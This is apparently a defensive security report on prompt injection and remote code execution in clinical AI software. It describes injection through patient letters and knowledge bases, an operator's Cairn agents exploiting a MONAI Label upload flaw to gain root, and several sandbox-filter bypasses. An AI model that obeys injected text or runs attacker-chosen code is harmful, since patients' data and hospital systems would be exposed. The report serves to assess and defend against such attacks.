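- someone who can write in a patient's free-text fields, perhaps through a staff account or another system that supplies the data
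- someone who can write in the knowledge base that the model searches

Kearns compared the original application with a redesign that divided the work among agents with fewer tools and less data. Across five models, the success rate fell from 42% to 25% for attacks through free-text fields and from 31% to 10% for attacks through the knowledge base. The redesign removed the route through the browser.

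Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 diagnosis. Attacks aimed outside the report, such as disclosing data or misusing tools, fell from 21.7% to 2.5%, although Kearns grouped the attacks this way only after the experiment. This suggests that restricting an agent protects other systems better than it protects the agent's own output. That is encouraging for preventing RCE, since running a command is outside the task of writing a report, but none of the study's attacks aimed for RCE.

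Kearns lists a malicious MCP server as a fourth attacker but did not test one. The redesign would block any new tools that such a server offered but would not detect a change in what a permitted tool did. In the threat model, Kearns also assumes that no attacker can reach the application server itself, which excludes attacks like the one on Ruflo's open tool server.

### Applying the three questions

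None of these threat models covers all the software a hospital might run. The table below applies the three questions from the introduction (who can supply input, what executes, and with which permissions) to seven configurations and the cohort assistant. The entries describe typical arrangements, inferred mainly from the designs and flaws in earlier sections. They are not survey results, and any one installation may differ.

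| Configuration | Who can supply input | What executes | Account and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants that write code over health records | Staff; authors of notes and letters; other users, if the assistant has a shared memory | Python or SQL written by the model | Service account with access to records, usually inside the hospital network |
| The cohort assistant, as an example of these | Staff on the chat page; GPs, other hospitals and patients through uploaded letters | A new Python script for each question | One service account that can read the letters and the reporting database, on a server in the hospital network |
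| Workflow builders that link records, mail and models | Anyone who can send an email or write in a record; anyone who can edit a workflow | Fixed steps; in some products also scripts or commands that launch tool servers | The builder's account and its stored passwords for linked systems, on a hospital server or in a vendor's cloud |
| FHIR and imaging tool servers | The model, influenced by text in records; anyone who can reach an open port | Fixed functions, unless one has a coding error or the server offers a code feature | A user's access token or one shared token, on a workstation or the hospital network |
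| Self-hosted model servers and chat interfaces | Users of every connected application; anyone who can reach the server; suppliers of model files | The model itself; an attacker's code if there is a flaw in reading tool calls or loading files | The server's account, often on a machine that several applications share |
| Imaging AI servers | Senders of images; suppliers of models; anyone who can reach the server | Image-analysis programs and the models they load | Service account with access to scans, on the imaging network |
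| Coding agents on staff computers | The user; authors of web pages, code and documents that the agent reads | Shell commands and local tool servers | The user's own login, on an office or home network |
| Vendor-hosted documentation tools with no code tool | Clinicians and patients, through speech; authors of imported notes | Nothing the model writes, if the vendor's description is accurate | The vendor's account in its own cloud, with a connection to the EHR |

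Prompt injection is most likely to lead to RCE where outsiders can supply text and the software is designed to run code the model writes. The cohort assistant, many coding agents, and workflow builders that allow scripts fit this description. A coding agent with no connection to patient records may still be a serious risk, because it often runs under the login of a developer or analyst who has access to them.

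The exposure of tool servers, model servers and imaging servers depends more on who can reach them over the network. An imaging server such as MONAI Label, which helps staff mark up scans, may not use a language model. In that case, the most important protection is an ordinary one, such as a login or a limit on which machines can connect.

The documentation tools are the least exposed to RCE through prompt injection. A patient could say something during a consultation that the model treats as an instruction, but the result would be a misleading note. The vendor's servers can still have ordinary security flaws, which a hospital has little chance of spotting from outside, and a break-in could affect many hospitals at once.

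The table also shows why a CVSS score can't replace the three questions. Suppose the cohort assistant has no sandbox, and an attack gives full control of its server. A nurse with a login could type a hostile request without anyone's help, while a stranger without one could write a hostile letter that a member of staff would have to upload. CVSS scores both attacks 8.8 because it assigns the same value, 0.62, to low privileges and required user interaction. But the first attack requires a staff login, whereas anyone who can get a letter into a patient's file can attempt the second. Stronger passwords would help against someone using a stolen account, but not against the letter.

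Analysts who agree about how the attack works could also score the letter almost two points apart. Under FIRST's guide, a malicious document counts as a local attack if the flaw is in the program that reads it, which would give the letter a score of 7.8. An analyst might also rate the attack's complexity as high, because FIRST's definition of low complexity requires that the attacker can expect repeatable success, and a model doesn't respond the same way every time. That would lower the score to 7.5 as a network attack or 7.0 as a local one.

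A system can move to a different row after the hospital has assessed it. If staff connect a documentation tool to a workflow builder, a sentence in a clinical note may reach a step that runs a script. If an analyst gives the cohort assistant a FHIR tool that can write to the EHR, code running on its server could alter live records instead of only reading a nightly copy. A hospital should repeat the assessment whenever someone adds a tool or a data source.

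### What vendors say about execution

Hospitals that buy their software need the vendor's help to fill in the table. Epic, the EHR supplier, is an important case because it is adding a platform, Agent Factory, that lets hospitals build their own agents. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026) reports that Epic announced the platform at a health technology conference. Hospitals will be able to assemble agents in a visual builder and supply them with local policies and knowledge bases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, early adopters are already using Agent Factory, and Epic expects to make it widely available in 2027. One early adopter, ECU Health, built an agent that summarises requests to transfer patients.

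Agent Factory seems to belong with the workflow builders. Epic says that hospitals can use it without writing code, but the agents they build might still run code. A visual builder could offer only fixed functions, or it could include a step in which the model writes and runs a script. Anyone who can edit a local policy in the knowledge bases can also add text that the agent reads, which is the kind of access Kearns's third attacker had.

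Vendors may also use agents in their own development work, so the row on coding agents can apply to them. In Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, Hain mentions using MCP servers for additional checks in Epic's development pipelines, and presents this as a way to improve the quality of Epic's code. An attacker who took over an agent that could change a product's code could harm hospitals that have no coding agents themselves.

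A hospital can ask any EHR or documentation vendor whether an agent can write and run code or only call fixed functions, which machine any such code runs on, and who approves tools that customers or other companies add.

The answers may be in technical documentation that only customers can see. If the vendor doesn't say whether an agent can run code, the hospital should write "unknown" in the column for what executes.

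## Attacks and exposure observed in the field

In September 2026, AI agents broke into a university's imaging AI server, one of the configurations in the threat-model table, and took full control of it. The server ran MONAI Label, an open-source program for labelling medical images. Other attackers have exploited programs that developers use to build language model applications, though the public reports don't mention any of those attacks happening in a hospital.

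### The attack on MONAI Label

Research teams use MONAI Label to mark up scans and train AI models on the results. Amazon's threat intelligence team learned of the attack when it found the attacker's own server on the open internet on 10 September, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. The server was running Cairn without a password. Cairn is an open-source framework that coordinates AI agents for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Anyone could read the operator's instructions and a record of what the agents had done. Amazon used these records to reconstruct an operation that began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours.

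Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes an operator who gave agents a list of network addresses at universities in East Asia, outside mainland China, and told them to "obtain shell access". The agents chose the methods themselves, and their attempts failed for nearly a full day.

At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours and 148 actions on a Redis server, a database that keeps its data in memory. It accepted connections without a login, but dozens of techniques for getting from the database to the operating system failed. The agents also found a flaw in Qdrant, a database that developers often use to search documents for a language model. The flaw let them make the server send requests on their behalf. They used it to map part of the internal network, then tried passwords on the services they found, but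 none worked.

At another university, the agents compiled about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers. They tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations over six hours, and none worked.

The attack on MONAI Label succeeded in four steps:

1. The agents identified the program and mapped its API, the set of requests that it accepts from other programs.
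2. They found an upload function that didn't check file names, which allowed path traversal.
3. They wrote files to places of their choosing on the server, about 11 minutes after they had begun to map the API.
4. In a later session, they used the flaw to plant a file of code and got the application to run it. This gave them a remote shell with root rights, the highest level of control over the server.

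The agents needed 11 minutes to write files and gained root access later, although the headline of IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* merges these last two steps. Software that monitored the server for unexpected new files could have alerted defenders before the attacker gained control.

The human operator then stepped in for one session, gave the agents a tunnel into the network of a second university that ran the same software, and told them to attack other machines there. Amazon believes the attacker had used the same flaw to get into that network, but has not confirmed it.

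### How sure Amazon is

Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, meaning that no fix existed when the attacker used it. According to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day*, Amazon concluded this because it found no fix, bug report, advisory or earlier mention of the flaw in vulnerability databases. That is good evidence that nobody had published the flaw, though someone else could still have known about it and kept it secret.

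Amazon has only moderate confidence in the link to China, which it based on instructions written in Simplified Chinese, timestamps in China's time zone, and targets that might interest the Chinese state. It did not connect the operator to a known group or a government. Language and timestamps are easy to fake, but the operator left the control server without a password and so may not have been careful enough to fake them. Hospitals would need much the same defences wherever the operator was from.

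### A server with no login

MONAI Label runs without a login by default, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could exploit the flaw. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8, the same as the one in LangChain's data-table agent. Ruflo's tool server was easy to attack because it also required no login by default, but MONAI Label had a coding error as well.

The agents gained root access at the university, but Infobae, citing The Hacker News, reports that the result on other machines would depend on their configuration. If the university had run MONAI Label under an account with few rights, the planted code would have started with only those rights, and the agents would have needed a second weakness to take over the machine.

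A login or a firewall rule could have hindered the attack without anyone knowing about the flaw. Checking MONAI Label against public advisories the day before the attack would not have revealed the flaw, and neither would a vendor's list of components, which helps only with flaws already published.

The agents' behaviour also suggests that obscurity protects specialised software less than hospitals may assume. MONAI Label is a research tool with a narrow purpose, and its newest version at the time dated from 2024. A human attacker might have skipped it for something more familiar, but the agents examined whatever answered at the addresses on their list. An agent could examine a small FHIR server, or a tool that a hospital wrote itself, in the same way.

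### The state of the fix

Amazon reported the flaw to the MONAI Label developers, who added a correction to the public source code on 19 October but did not release a new version then. *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026), from the Japanese news site Mynavi News, reports that the project published its advisory on 18 November, Amazon published its findings on 20 November, and version 0.8.6, which contains the fix, came out on 22 November. The flaw, CVE-2026-133968, affects version 0.8.5 and all earlier versions.

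Hospitals and universities therefore had no corrected release to install until 75 days after the operation began. For the last 34 of those days, anyone could have identified the flaw by reading the changed source code. There was a similar period for the Figma tool server.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue, Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA added the MONAI Label flaw on 23 November, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan* (2026). NewsBreak's copy of the agency's notice, *CISA adds two known exploited vulnerabilities to catalog*, lists the same CVE. The catalogue's repair deadlines apply to US federal civilian agencies, which excludes most hospitals, but any hospital can use the catalogue to decide what to update first.

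Besides updating, the developers recommend keeping the server off untrusted networks, turning on the login and running the program under an unprivileged account. If an older version was reachable from an untrusted network, they advise checking for suspicious file changes before putting the server back into service.

### What the attack means for a hospital

In this case, the attacker was the one using language models. The accounts of the attack describe a flaw in an ordinary upload function and no prompt injection. The case is therefore evidence about the second way into clinical software, through a server that an attacker can reach directly. It doesn't show how often a hostile referral letter would work.

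The victims were universities, and Amazon has not reported any theft of patient data or medical images. This does not prove that nothing was taken, because an attacker with root access could have read anything on the server. It is also unclear whether the server held scans of real patients, since researchers often use public or anonymised collections.

In a hospital, the same program would probably run on the imaging network with access to patients' scans. An intruder could copy the scans or use the server to reach other machines, as the operator tried to do at the second university. An intruder could also change the labels, which would be harder to notice. If somebody moved the outlines of tumours and researchers then trained a model on those scans, the model would learn the wrong outlines, and the error could remain after the break-in ended.

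### Earlier flaws in MONAI

MONAI Label is part of the larger MONAI project. The project's main toolkit, a library for building medical imaging AI, is a separate package with its own version numbers and flaws.

Two of the flaws involve zip archives. A program that unpacks an archive without checking the file names stored in it can write files outside the intended folder. GitLab's advisory database describes one such flaw, which could let a malicious archive overwrite a user's files or plant something that loads when the computer starts. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-58755* (2025) dates this flaw to 9 September 2025 and gives it a severity score of 8.8.

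The second, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026), became public the following January and has a severity score of only 5.3. It affected a function that downloads files from a private model collection and didn't use the safe unpacking routine that similar MONAI functions already used. A developer who fixes one case of path traversal therefore has to look for the same mistake elsewhere. The MONAI Label flaw is the same kind of error, but it was in a different package and involved an upload to the server.

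A third flaw in the toolkit involves unsafe deserialisation, the weakness that lets some model files run code when a program loads them. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-58756* gives it a score of 8.8 and estimates a 1.23% probability of exploitation, compared with 0.12% for the first archive flaw. Such estimates can help a hospital rank flaws that are already public, but not zero-days, and the one MONAI flaw that CISA lists as exploited began as a zero-day.

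An attacker would have to get a doctored file to a MONAI user to exploit the archive flaws. A login on the server wouldn't prevent that. A hospital with both packages needs to update each one and control where its archives and models come from.

### Exploited software for language model applications

CISA's catalogue also includes programs that developers use to build or run language model applications. A vendor may have built any of them into a product that a hospital uses.

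| Software | Purpose | Exploited flaw | What the flaw allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Building AI applications and workflows | CVE-2026-9198 | Running code on the server without a login |
| LiteLLM | Connecting applications to different models | CVE-2026-42271 | Command injection |
| LiteLLM | Connecting applications to different models | CVE-2026-42208 | SQL injection |
| MLflow | Managing machine-learning projects | CVE-2026-64849 | Making the server send requests for the attacker |

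The Langflow flaw is the clearest case of remote code execution. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) reports that attackers can exploit it on a default installation and that it has a severity score of 9.8. Langflow's developers fixed it in version 1.10.1 in July. CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on 5 August and gave federal agencies two days to install the update. At the time, there was no public information on how attackers had used it. CISA has listed at least one other Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-55255, according to *CISA Adds Three Known Exploited Vulnerabilities to Catalog*, an agency notice reposted on thenote.app.

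LiteLLM would be an attractive target in a hospital because every prompt passes through it to reach the model, and it usually stores the keys for paid model services. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* covers the command injection, and thenote.app's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog* covers the SQL injection. If a documentation assistant shared a LiteLLM server with other applications, an intruder on that server might be able to read parts of patients' notes without accessing the EHR.

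Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, explains that the flaw lets an attacker without a login make an exposed server send requests. The flaw does not run code. The Cairn agents used a flaw of this type in Qdrant to map an internal network. It got them no further, though a different network might have contained something more useful to them.

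In the Langflow and MLflow cases, the attacker sends a request directly to the server and doesn't need to manipulate a model's output. Most of the published flaws that Wang and colleagues counted were also traditional ones, but such a catalogue could underrepresent prompt injection. A web request that exploits a known flaw often leaves a recognisable trace in the server's logs, while a malicious sentence in a document can look like any other text, and the resulting command comes from the hospital's own software.

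The Hacker News describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the language model DeepSeek, through a framework called Hermes Agent, to attack machines on the internet. The agent tried to exploit another critical Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33017, which also has a score of 9.8, but the target's restrictive configuration blocked it. The agent then researched other flaws on its own, including some in the workflow builder n8n. A hospital that locks down one server therefore still has to consider the other programs it runs.

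### How often AI agents get in

An entry in CISA's catalogue means that somebody has exploited the flaw, but it doesn't include the number of victims. Wang and colleagues scanned the internet to estimate how many servers were vulnerable. They didn't estimate how many servers attackers had broken into, and their scan can't show what share of the vulnerable servers were in healthcare.

Records of attacks give a better idea of how often an AI agent gets in. Help Net Security summarises the findings of three other security companies that have documented Cairn in real attacks:

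- NorForge found more than 20 unprotected Cairn control panels. The largest group of attackers behind them had run more than 1,100 projects, mostly against targets in the United States, Japan and Australia. About one task in ten reached its goal, and the successful ones took just under 23 hours on average.
- Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 examined 25 operations against semiconductor companies, defence companies and civil society groups. The attacker breached 10 of them.
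- Gambit Security traced a campaign against online retailers in which an attacker used Cairn with two other AI tools. At least 27 companies were victims, and the attacker stole more than 600,000 unexpired card records.

Compared with these figures, 11 minutes looks unusually fast, although it covers only the time from mapping one program to writing a file. The success rates of 10% and 40% can't be used to predict the risk to a hospital, because the attackers chose different targets and the companies counted different things. Even a low success rate offers little reassurance, though, because an agent costs little to run and an attacker can accept nine failures for one success.

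None of the targets in these summaries is a hospital, which may reflect what the attackers wanted. Card records are easy to sell, and the groups with suspected links to China seem to have been interested in research and strategic industries. A criminal who wanted medical records could give the same agents a list of hospital addresses.

### No confirmed case in a clinical language model product

None of these attacks achieved remote code execution through a clinical product built on a language model. Among the confirmed targets, MONAI Label is medical software, but it was the attacker who used a language model. Langflow and LiteLLM are parts of language model applications, but the reports don't identify a clinical application among the victims.

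This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. CISA's catalogue lists vulnerable software but not the organisations breached, so a hospital could have been breached through the Langflow flaw without anyone outside knowing. Investigators might also record a stolen account or an infected server without establishing that the first command came from a model. Amazon could describe the MONAI Label attack step by step only because the attacker had left the records public.

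Clinical products with a code interpreter are also uncommon, so attackers have had few to target. A hospital therefore can't infer from the absence of cases how well such products would resist attacks as they spread.

### Responding to an attacker that doesn't stop

Unit 42 recommends careful control of accounts, fewer exposed systems and regular updates, because most of the attacks it examined relied on weak passwords, faulty logins and old flaws. Gambit's researchers, however, argue that fast updating is no longer enough. Both can be right, because updates would have closed the old flaws in Unit 42's cases, but no update existed for MONAI Label when the agents found its flaw.

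Amazon advises organisations to let reliable alerts trigger an automatic response, with people supervising the outcome instead of approving each step. An agent can go from exploring a program to writing files before an analyst has finished reading the first alert, and a hospital may have no analyst on duty overnight.

Automatic responses to attacks can interrupt patient care in a hospital. Disconnecting a research server used for labelling images would delay a study, but disconnecting the server that holds medication orders could leave a ward without its prescriptions, even if the alarm was false. A hospital should decide in advance which servers software may disconnect on its own and which need a human decision. Gambit advises companies to identify the systems their revenue depends on and to prove that they can restore them under attack. A hospital's list would begin with the systems that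 staff need to treat patients, and staff would have to practise working without them.

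## Isolating the code that a model writes

The cohort assistant runs each script the model writes directly on its application server, so an attacker's script would have all of the service account's access. Running the scripts in a sandbox can reduce the damage, but people use "sandbox" for anything from a list of forbidden Python functions to a separate virtual machine.

A script can do calculations in its own memory, but it has to make a system call to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the whole machine, so an attacker who can exploit a flaw in it can usually get out of any sandbox that relies on it. Isolation methods differ mainly in what they put between the script and the host's kernel.

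### Restrictions inside the language

The lightest sandboxes work within Python. A filter checks which libraries a script imports and which functions it calls, and blocks anything the developer hasn't permitted. Smolagents, a framework for agents that write Python, has a local executor of this kind.

An attacker needs only one gap in the filter. Python objects hold references to other objects, so a script can often follow them from a harmless object to one that can run commands. The script also runs inside the application's process, so once it gets past the filter, it has all the application's permissions.

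Researchers have found such gaps in smolagents more than once. In July, OSV's advisory *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) described how attackers could run any code on the host through modules and functions that the executor permitted. Version 1.17.0 fixed the flaw. In September, OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) reported another bypass, through special attributes of Python objects that the filter didn't fully check. The attack starts with a prompt injection that gets the agent to write the code, so an agent that reads letters might be exposed to it.

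Hugging Face, the company behind smolagents, doesn't claim that the filter is enough. Its *Python code executors* says that the local executor "is not a security sandbox", and its smolagents tutorial says that the only secure way to run model-written code is to isolate it from the local environment.

The workflow builder n8n, which lets users add a step that runs Python, has had a longer series of bypasses. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2025-68668* describes one from December 2025 that let a user run commands on the host. The entry suggests switching to n8n's newer Python runner as a workaround. Within a month, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) reported a bypass of the newer runner. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494* reported another bypass in February, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) reported one in June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical and High Severity n8n Sandbox Flaws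 Allow RCE* also describes a similar gap, with a severity score of 9.9, in the checks on n8n's JavaScript expressions.

Exploiting these n8n flaws requires an account that can create or edit workflows. A hostile letter could trigger them only if someone had built a workflow that passes code the model writes to the vulnerable step.

The damage depended on where n8n ran the code. With the default internal runner, a bypass could give the attacker control of the whole n8n host. With an external runner, the code ran in a separate container, which INCIBE says significantly reduces the impact. The attacker might still interfere with other tasks on the same runner, according to NVD.

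Language filters add very little delay, since nothing new has to start. They can work for narrow jobs, such as a body mass index calculator that accepts only arithmetic. A question about a cohort usually needs a data analysis library such as pandas, and every permitted library adds hundreds of functions that the filter's author has to consider. For the cohort assistant, a filter can catch mistakes but shouldn't be the boundary that protects patient data.

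### Restricted processes

A stronger approach is to run the script in its own process and have the kernel enforce the limits. On Linux, seccomp restricts which system calls a process may make, and Landlock restricts which files and network ports it may use. These limits still apply if the script gets around Python's rules, because the kernel checks requests from any code in the process. To escape, an attacker has to find a mistake in the limits or exploit a kernel flaw through a system call that is still allowed.

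*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool for AI agents that combines these features and needs no administrator rights. The tool added about 5 milliseconds to start-up, and a database ran inside it at normal speed. It can also split a task into stages with different limits. For example, one stage could read patient data without network access, and the next could contact an outside service but receive only what the first stage passed on.

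Sandlock relies on the host's kernel being secure, and Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of its threat model. Its memory limit is meant more for buggy code than for hostile code, and they recommend Linux's control groups (cgroups) against an attacker who tries to exhaust the machine's resources. Sandlock also requires Linux 6.12 or later, which could rule out older hospital servers. On servers that can run it, it would suit short scripts that analyse one table.

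Coding agents often use this kind of isolation, but a hospital can't assume that it is on. In July 2026, *Harness Engineering* compared eleven agents and found that OpenAI's Codex had operating system limits built in, Anthropic's Claude Code offered them as an option, and Mistral Vibe had none. An analyst who installs one of these agents on a computer with access to patient records should check the setting first.

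### Containers

A container gives a program its own files, processes and network connections, but all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel. An attacker can escape through a kernel flaw or a careless setting, such as one that gives the container access to a folder on the host.

Docker's standard settings block 44 of more than 300 system calls, according to *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), which checked the figure against a current version. Operators can turn this protection off, deliberately or not, by running a container in "privileged" mode. The only container product among the five sandboxes the paper compared ran in this mode by default.

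Containers share the host's kernel, so a published kernel flaw that ordinary programs can trigger threatens every container until the hospital updates the host. Language models may also make escapes easier to attempt. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests, capable frontier models have found and exploited known kinds of container weakness.

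Containers otherwise suit hospital work well. They can run unmodified statistics and imaging libraries, and many IT departments already know how to manage them. A well-configured container is much safer than running scripts directly on the application server, but when a letter from an unknown sender might have influenced the code, a hospital should prefer a boundary that doesn't depend on the host's kernel alone.

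### gVisor's user-space kernel

gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel in front of the real one. This kernel is an ordinary program, called the Sentry, that receives the script's system calls and carries out most of the work itself. When it needs the host, it can make only a limited set of calls (84 in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests). An attacker therefore has to take control of the Sentry and then find a way through the few calls it is allowed to make.

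Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded which host system calls each sandbox used while running the same simple and demanding jobs. The container product used 57 to 62 different calls, gVisor used 33 to 41, and the three products based on small virtual machines used between 5 and 25. A sandbox that uses fewer calls exposes less of the host's kernel to an attacker, but the count doesn't measure how many flaws the exposed part contains. The container also ran in privileged mode, so it poorly represents a carefully configured one.

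The extra layer makes system calls slower, and some programs that depend on unusual kernel features don't work properly. A script that loads one table and calculates a survival curve makes few system calls, so it should slow down only a little. One that opens thousands of separate image slices would probably slow down more.

Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) used gVisor in *Readie* to run scripts with pandas, the machine-learning library PyTorch and common image-processing packages, a set close to what a research hospital needs. At least one healthcare company has also run its agents in gVisor.

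### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel. Firecracker, developed by Amazon, runs very small virtual machines (microVMs) with only a few virtual devices. Even if an attacker's code takes over the microVM's kernel, it still has to break through Firecracker or the virtualisation features of the processor and host to reach the hospital's server.

A microVM is a good choice for code that handles files from outside, such as scans from another hospital, because a flaw in an image library would expose only the microVM. However, the host has to support hardware virtualisation, and a hospital server that is itself a virtual machine may not provide this. Image analysis may also need a graphics processor, which some microVM systems can't make available to the code inside. NVIDIA, the chip maker, calls running model-written Python in Firecracker "resource and engineering intensive".

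Isolation software also needs regular updates. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of isolation engines usually had a fix ready when a coordinated disclosure became public. Products built on those engines took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new versions, and one hosted service didn't reveal its version. One microVM engine had no published flaws, but it also had no public programme of automated testing and no academic study, so nobody can tell whether it is safe or just unexamined. A hospital should ask its vendor which engine and version the product runs, as well as the type of isolation.

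### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact code format that browsers can run alongside JavaScript. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can't make system calls. It can only use functions provided by the surrounding program, called the runtime. To escape this isolation, an attacker has to find a flaw in the runtime or misuse one of those functions.

How well isolation works depends on what the surrounding program lets the isolated code access. In the n8n bypass of December 2025, users could still run commands on the host from a step that used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in WebAssembly.

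WebAssembly programs start quickly. *Kirin* (2026), which describes a system for managing them on servers, found that even their slowest starts were about five times faster than Docker's when the program only returned a greeting. Real data analysis is harder to run in WebAssembly because many Python libraries contain compiled parts that need a special build. An imaging package that works in a container may therefore not be available.

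NVIDIA suggests running Pyodide in the user's browser, which would keep the model's code off the server. Two of the applications that resisted Liu and colleagues' attacks did the same. But the cohort assistant's server would have to send patient data to the nurse's computer before the script could analyse it. Running code in the browser makes more sense for a calculator, or for charts of totals that the nurse is allowed to see.

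### How long a fresh sandbox takes to start

Wang and Zheng give rough start-up times for several methods. Two studies of short cloud jobs, *Nanvix* (2026) and *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025), separately measured some of these methods. The table shows the times in milliseconds, with a dash where a study gives no figure.

| Method | Wang and Zheng | *Nanvix* (median) | *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (mean) |
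|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process (Sandlock) | 6 | – | – |
| WebAssembly (Wasmtime) | – | – | 5.6 |
| Docker container | 300 | – | – |
| gVisor | 200 | 161 | – |
| Firecracker | 100 | 1,055 the first time; 69 for a known function | 94.1 from scratch; 30.1 with the set-up done in advance |

The figures for Firecracker range from 30 milliseconds to more than a second, so preparation can matter more than the choice of method. Typical values also leave out slow starts, such as the one in a hundred gVisor starts that took longer than 1.1 seconds in the *Nanvix* tests. The WebAssembly figure is for a function that does nothing, and the same study found that WebAssembly's start-up time was more sensitive to the complexity of the code.

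For data analysis, most of the wait before a script can run comes from loading libraries. Sivaraman and colleagues measured this wait for 1,535 scripts, each in a new gVisor sandbox. Creating the sandbox took about 0.3 seconds. The average wait was almost 5 seconds when the libraries were already installed in a shared image, and about 17 seconds when each sandbox had to install its own.

They loaded common combinations of libraries once, saved a copy of the sandbox's memory, and started each new sandbox from the most suitable copy. This reduced the average to 0.77 seconds with only 33 saved copies. Scripts from a set that the system hadn't been tuned for took 1.86 seconds on average, and one in 20 took more than 7 seconds.

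Wang and Zheng worry about delays of a few hundred milliseconds because a coding agent may run dozens of commands a minute. The cohort assistant normally runs one script per question, after the model has spent some time writing it, so a nurse would hardly notice a delay of one second.

### What isolation leaves open

A sandbox limits how code can escape, but most of the harm in a hospital could come from what the hospital puts into the sandbox or accepts from it.

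If the operator makes the whole folder of referral letters available in a microVM, a hostile script can read every letter without escaping the microVM. If the folder is writable, the script can also alter or delete the letters.

Credentials can give a script access to much more than its local files. Applications often pass a database password to a program through an environment variable, a named setting that the program's code can read. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56777* (2026) describes another bypass in n8n's Python step that, under one configuration, could disclose the environment variables of the process that ran the code. A hostile script in the cohort assistant's sandbox could read the reporting database's password without a bypass if the script's own environment contained it.

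A script that steals a password can do more harm if it has network access, because it could use the password to query the whole database and send the results to an outside machine. Containers can often reach the internet by default, and sometimes other servers on the hospital network. Allowing connections to only one trusted outside service doesn't always keep the data from an attacker, who may have an account with that service.

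Code in a sandbox can attack the application through the results it returns. A Python program that receives a table from a sandbox may expect it in pickle format, which can run code when loaded. The attacker's code then runs in the application, outside the sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) describes a flaw of this type in the part of smolagents that communicates with remote sandboxes. Hugging Face now recommends JSON, a plain data format, and leaves pickle off by default. Readie's client also rebuilds Python objects from the sandbox's reply, so a hospital that copied its fast start-up should replace that part of the design.

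A script's output can cause problems even when it is plain text. The cohort assistant puts each result into a new prompt, so a script could print a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. It could also print web code that runs in the nurse's browser if the chat page displays it without sanitizing it. A script that does nothing the kernel would block can still return the wrong number of patients.

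### A baseline for the cohort assistant

In the original design, the script queried the reporting database itself. A safer version would have to separate fetching the data from analysing it. For the diabetes nurse's question about missed eye examinations, it could work like this:

1. The model chooses the columns it needs from a list that the hospital has approved, and writes a script to analyse them.
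2. The application server checks the choice and fetches the data with a fixed, parameterised query. The extract has one row for each patient with type 2 diabetes, with an age and the date of the last eye examination. It contains no names, addresses or hospital numbers.
3. A separate runner starts a fresh sandbox from a fixed image that already contains Python and the usual analysis libraries. gVisor or a microVM would be a suitable boundary.
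4. The runner copies in the script and the extract. The file system is read-only, apart from a small temporary area in memory. The sandbox has no network connection, no passwords and no access to the letters.
5. The script runs with limits on time, memory, the number of processes and the size of its output. Thirty seconds, which is the default in smolagents, and 2 GB of memory would be reasonable starting values for a count like this.
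6. The runner returns the result as JSON and destroys the sandbox, whether or not the script succeeded.
7. The server checks that the result has the expected form, in this case one whole number no larger than the number of rows in the extract. It rejects anything else.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. If the server let the model write the SQL for the extract, model-written code would again run with access to the whole database. The hospital also has to limit how many rows and columns one question can request. Removing names doesn't make the extract anonymous, since a 97-year-old with a rare disease may be easy to recognise.

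Error messages need the same treatment as results, because they also go back to the model. A hostile script could put any text into an error message, so the server should pass on only the type of error and the line number. It should also start a new sandbox for each attempt and stop after a few attempts.

Suppose a letter gets the model to write a script that looks for other patients' letters and sends them to an outside server. In this design, the script would run, but it would find only the extract and could not send it anywhere. It could still return a false count or, if the answer is a table, include more of the extract than the nurse asked for. To do more, the attacker would have to break out of the sandbox within 30 seconds and without an outside connection.

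The hospital can test most of these limits without a model. An administrator can use the sandbox to run harmless scripts that try to contact a test server, write to the image, list environment variables, use too much memory or run forever. Each attempt should fail. Repeating the tests after every update would catch a setting that somebody loosened to solve another problem.

### Whether the restrictions prevent useful work

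Liu and colleagues doubted that conventional sandboxes would suit applications built on language models. They argued that sandboxes tend to be large, which makes lightweight applications harder to deploy, and that strict limits could break the framework's functions.

The start-up measurements largely resolve the concern about weight, at least for an application that runs one script per question. The concern about function is more serious. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 sessions in which agents worked on data analysis and coding tasks. In 30.8% of them, the agent needed packages after its first step that it hadn't already used. A script that needs a package will fail if the package isn't in the sandbox's image and the sandbox has no network access.

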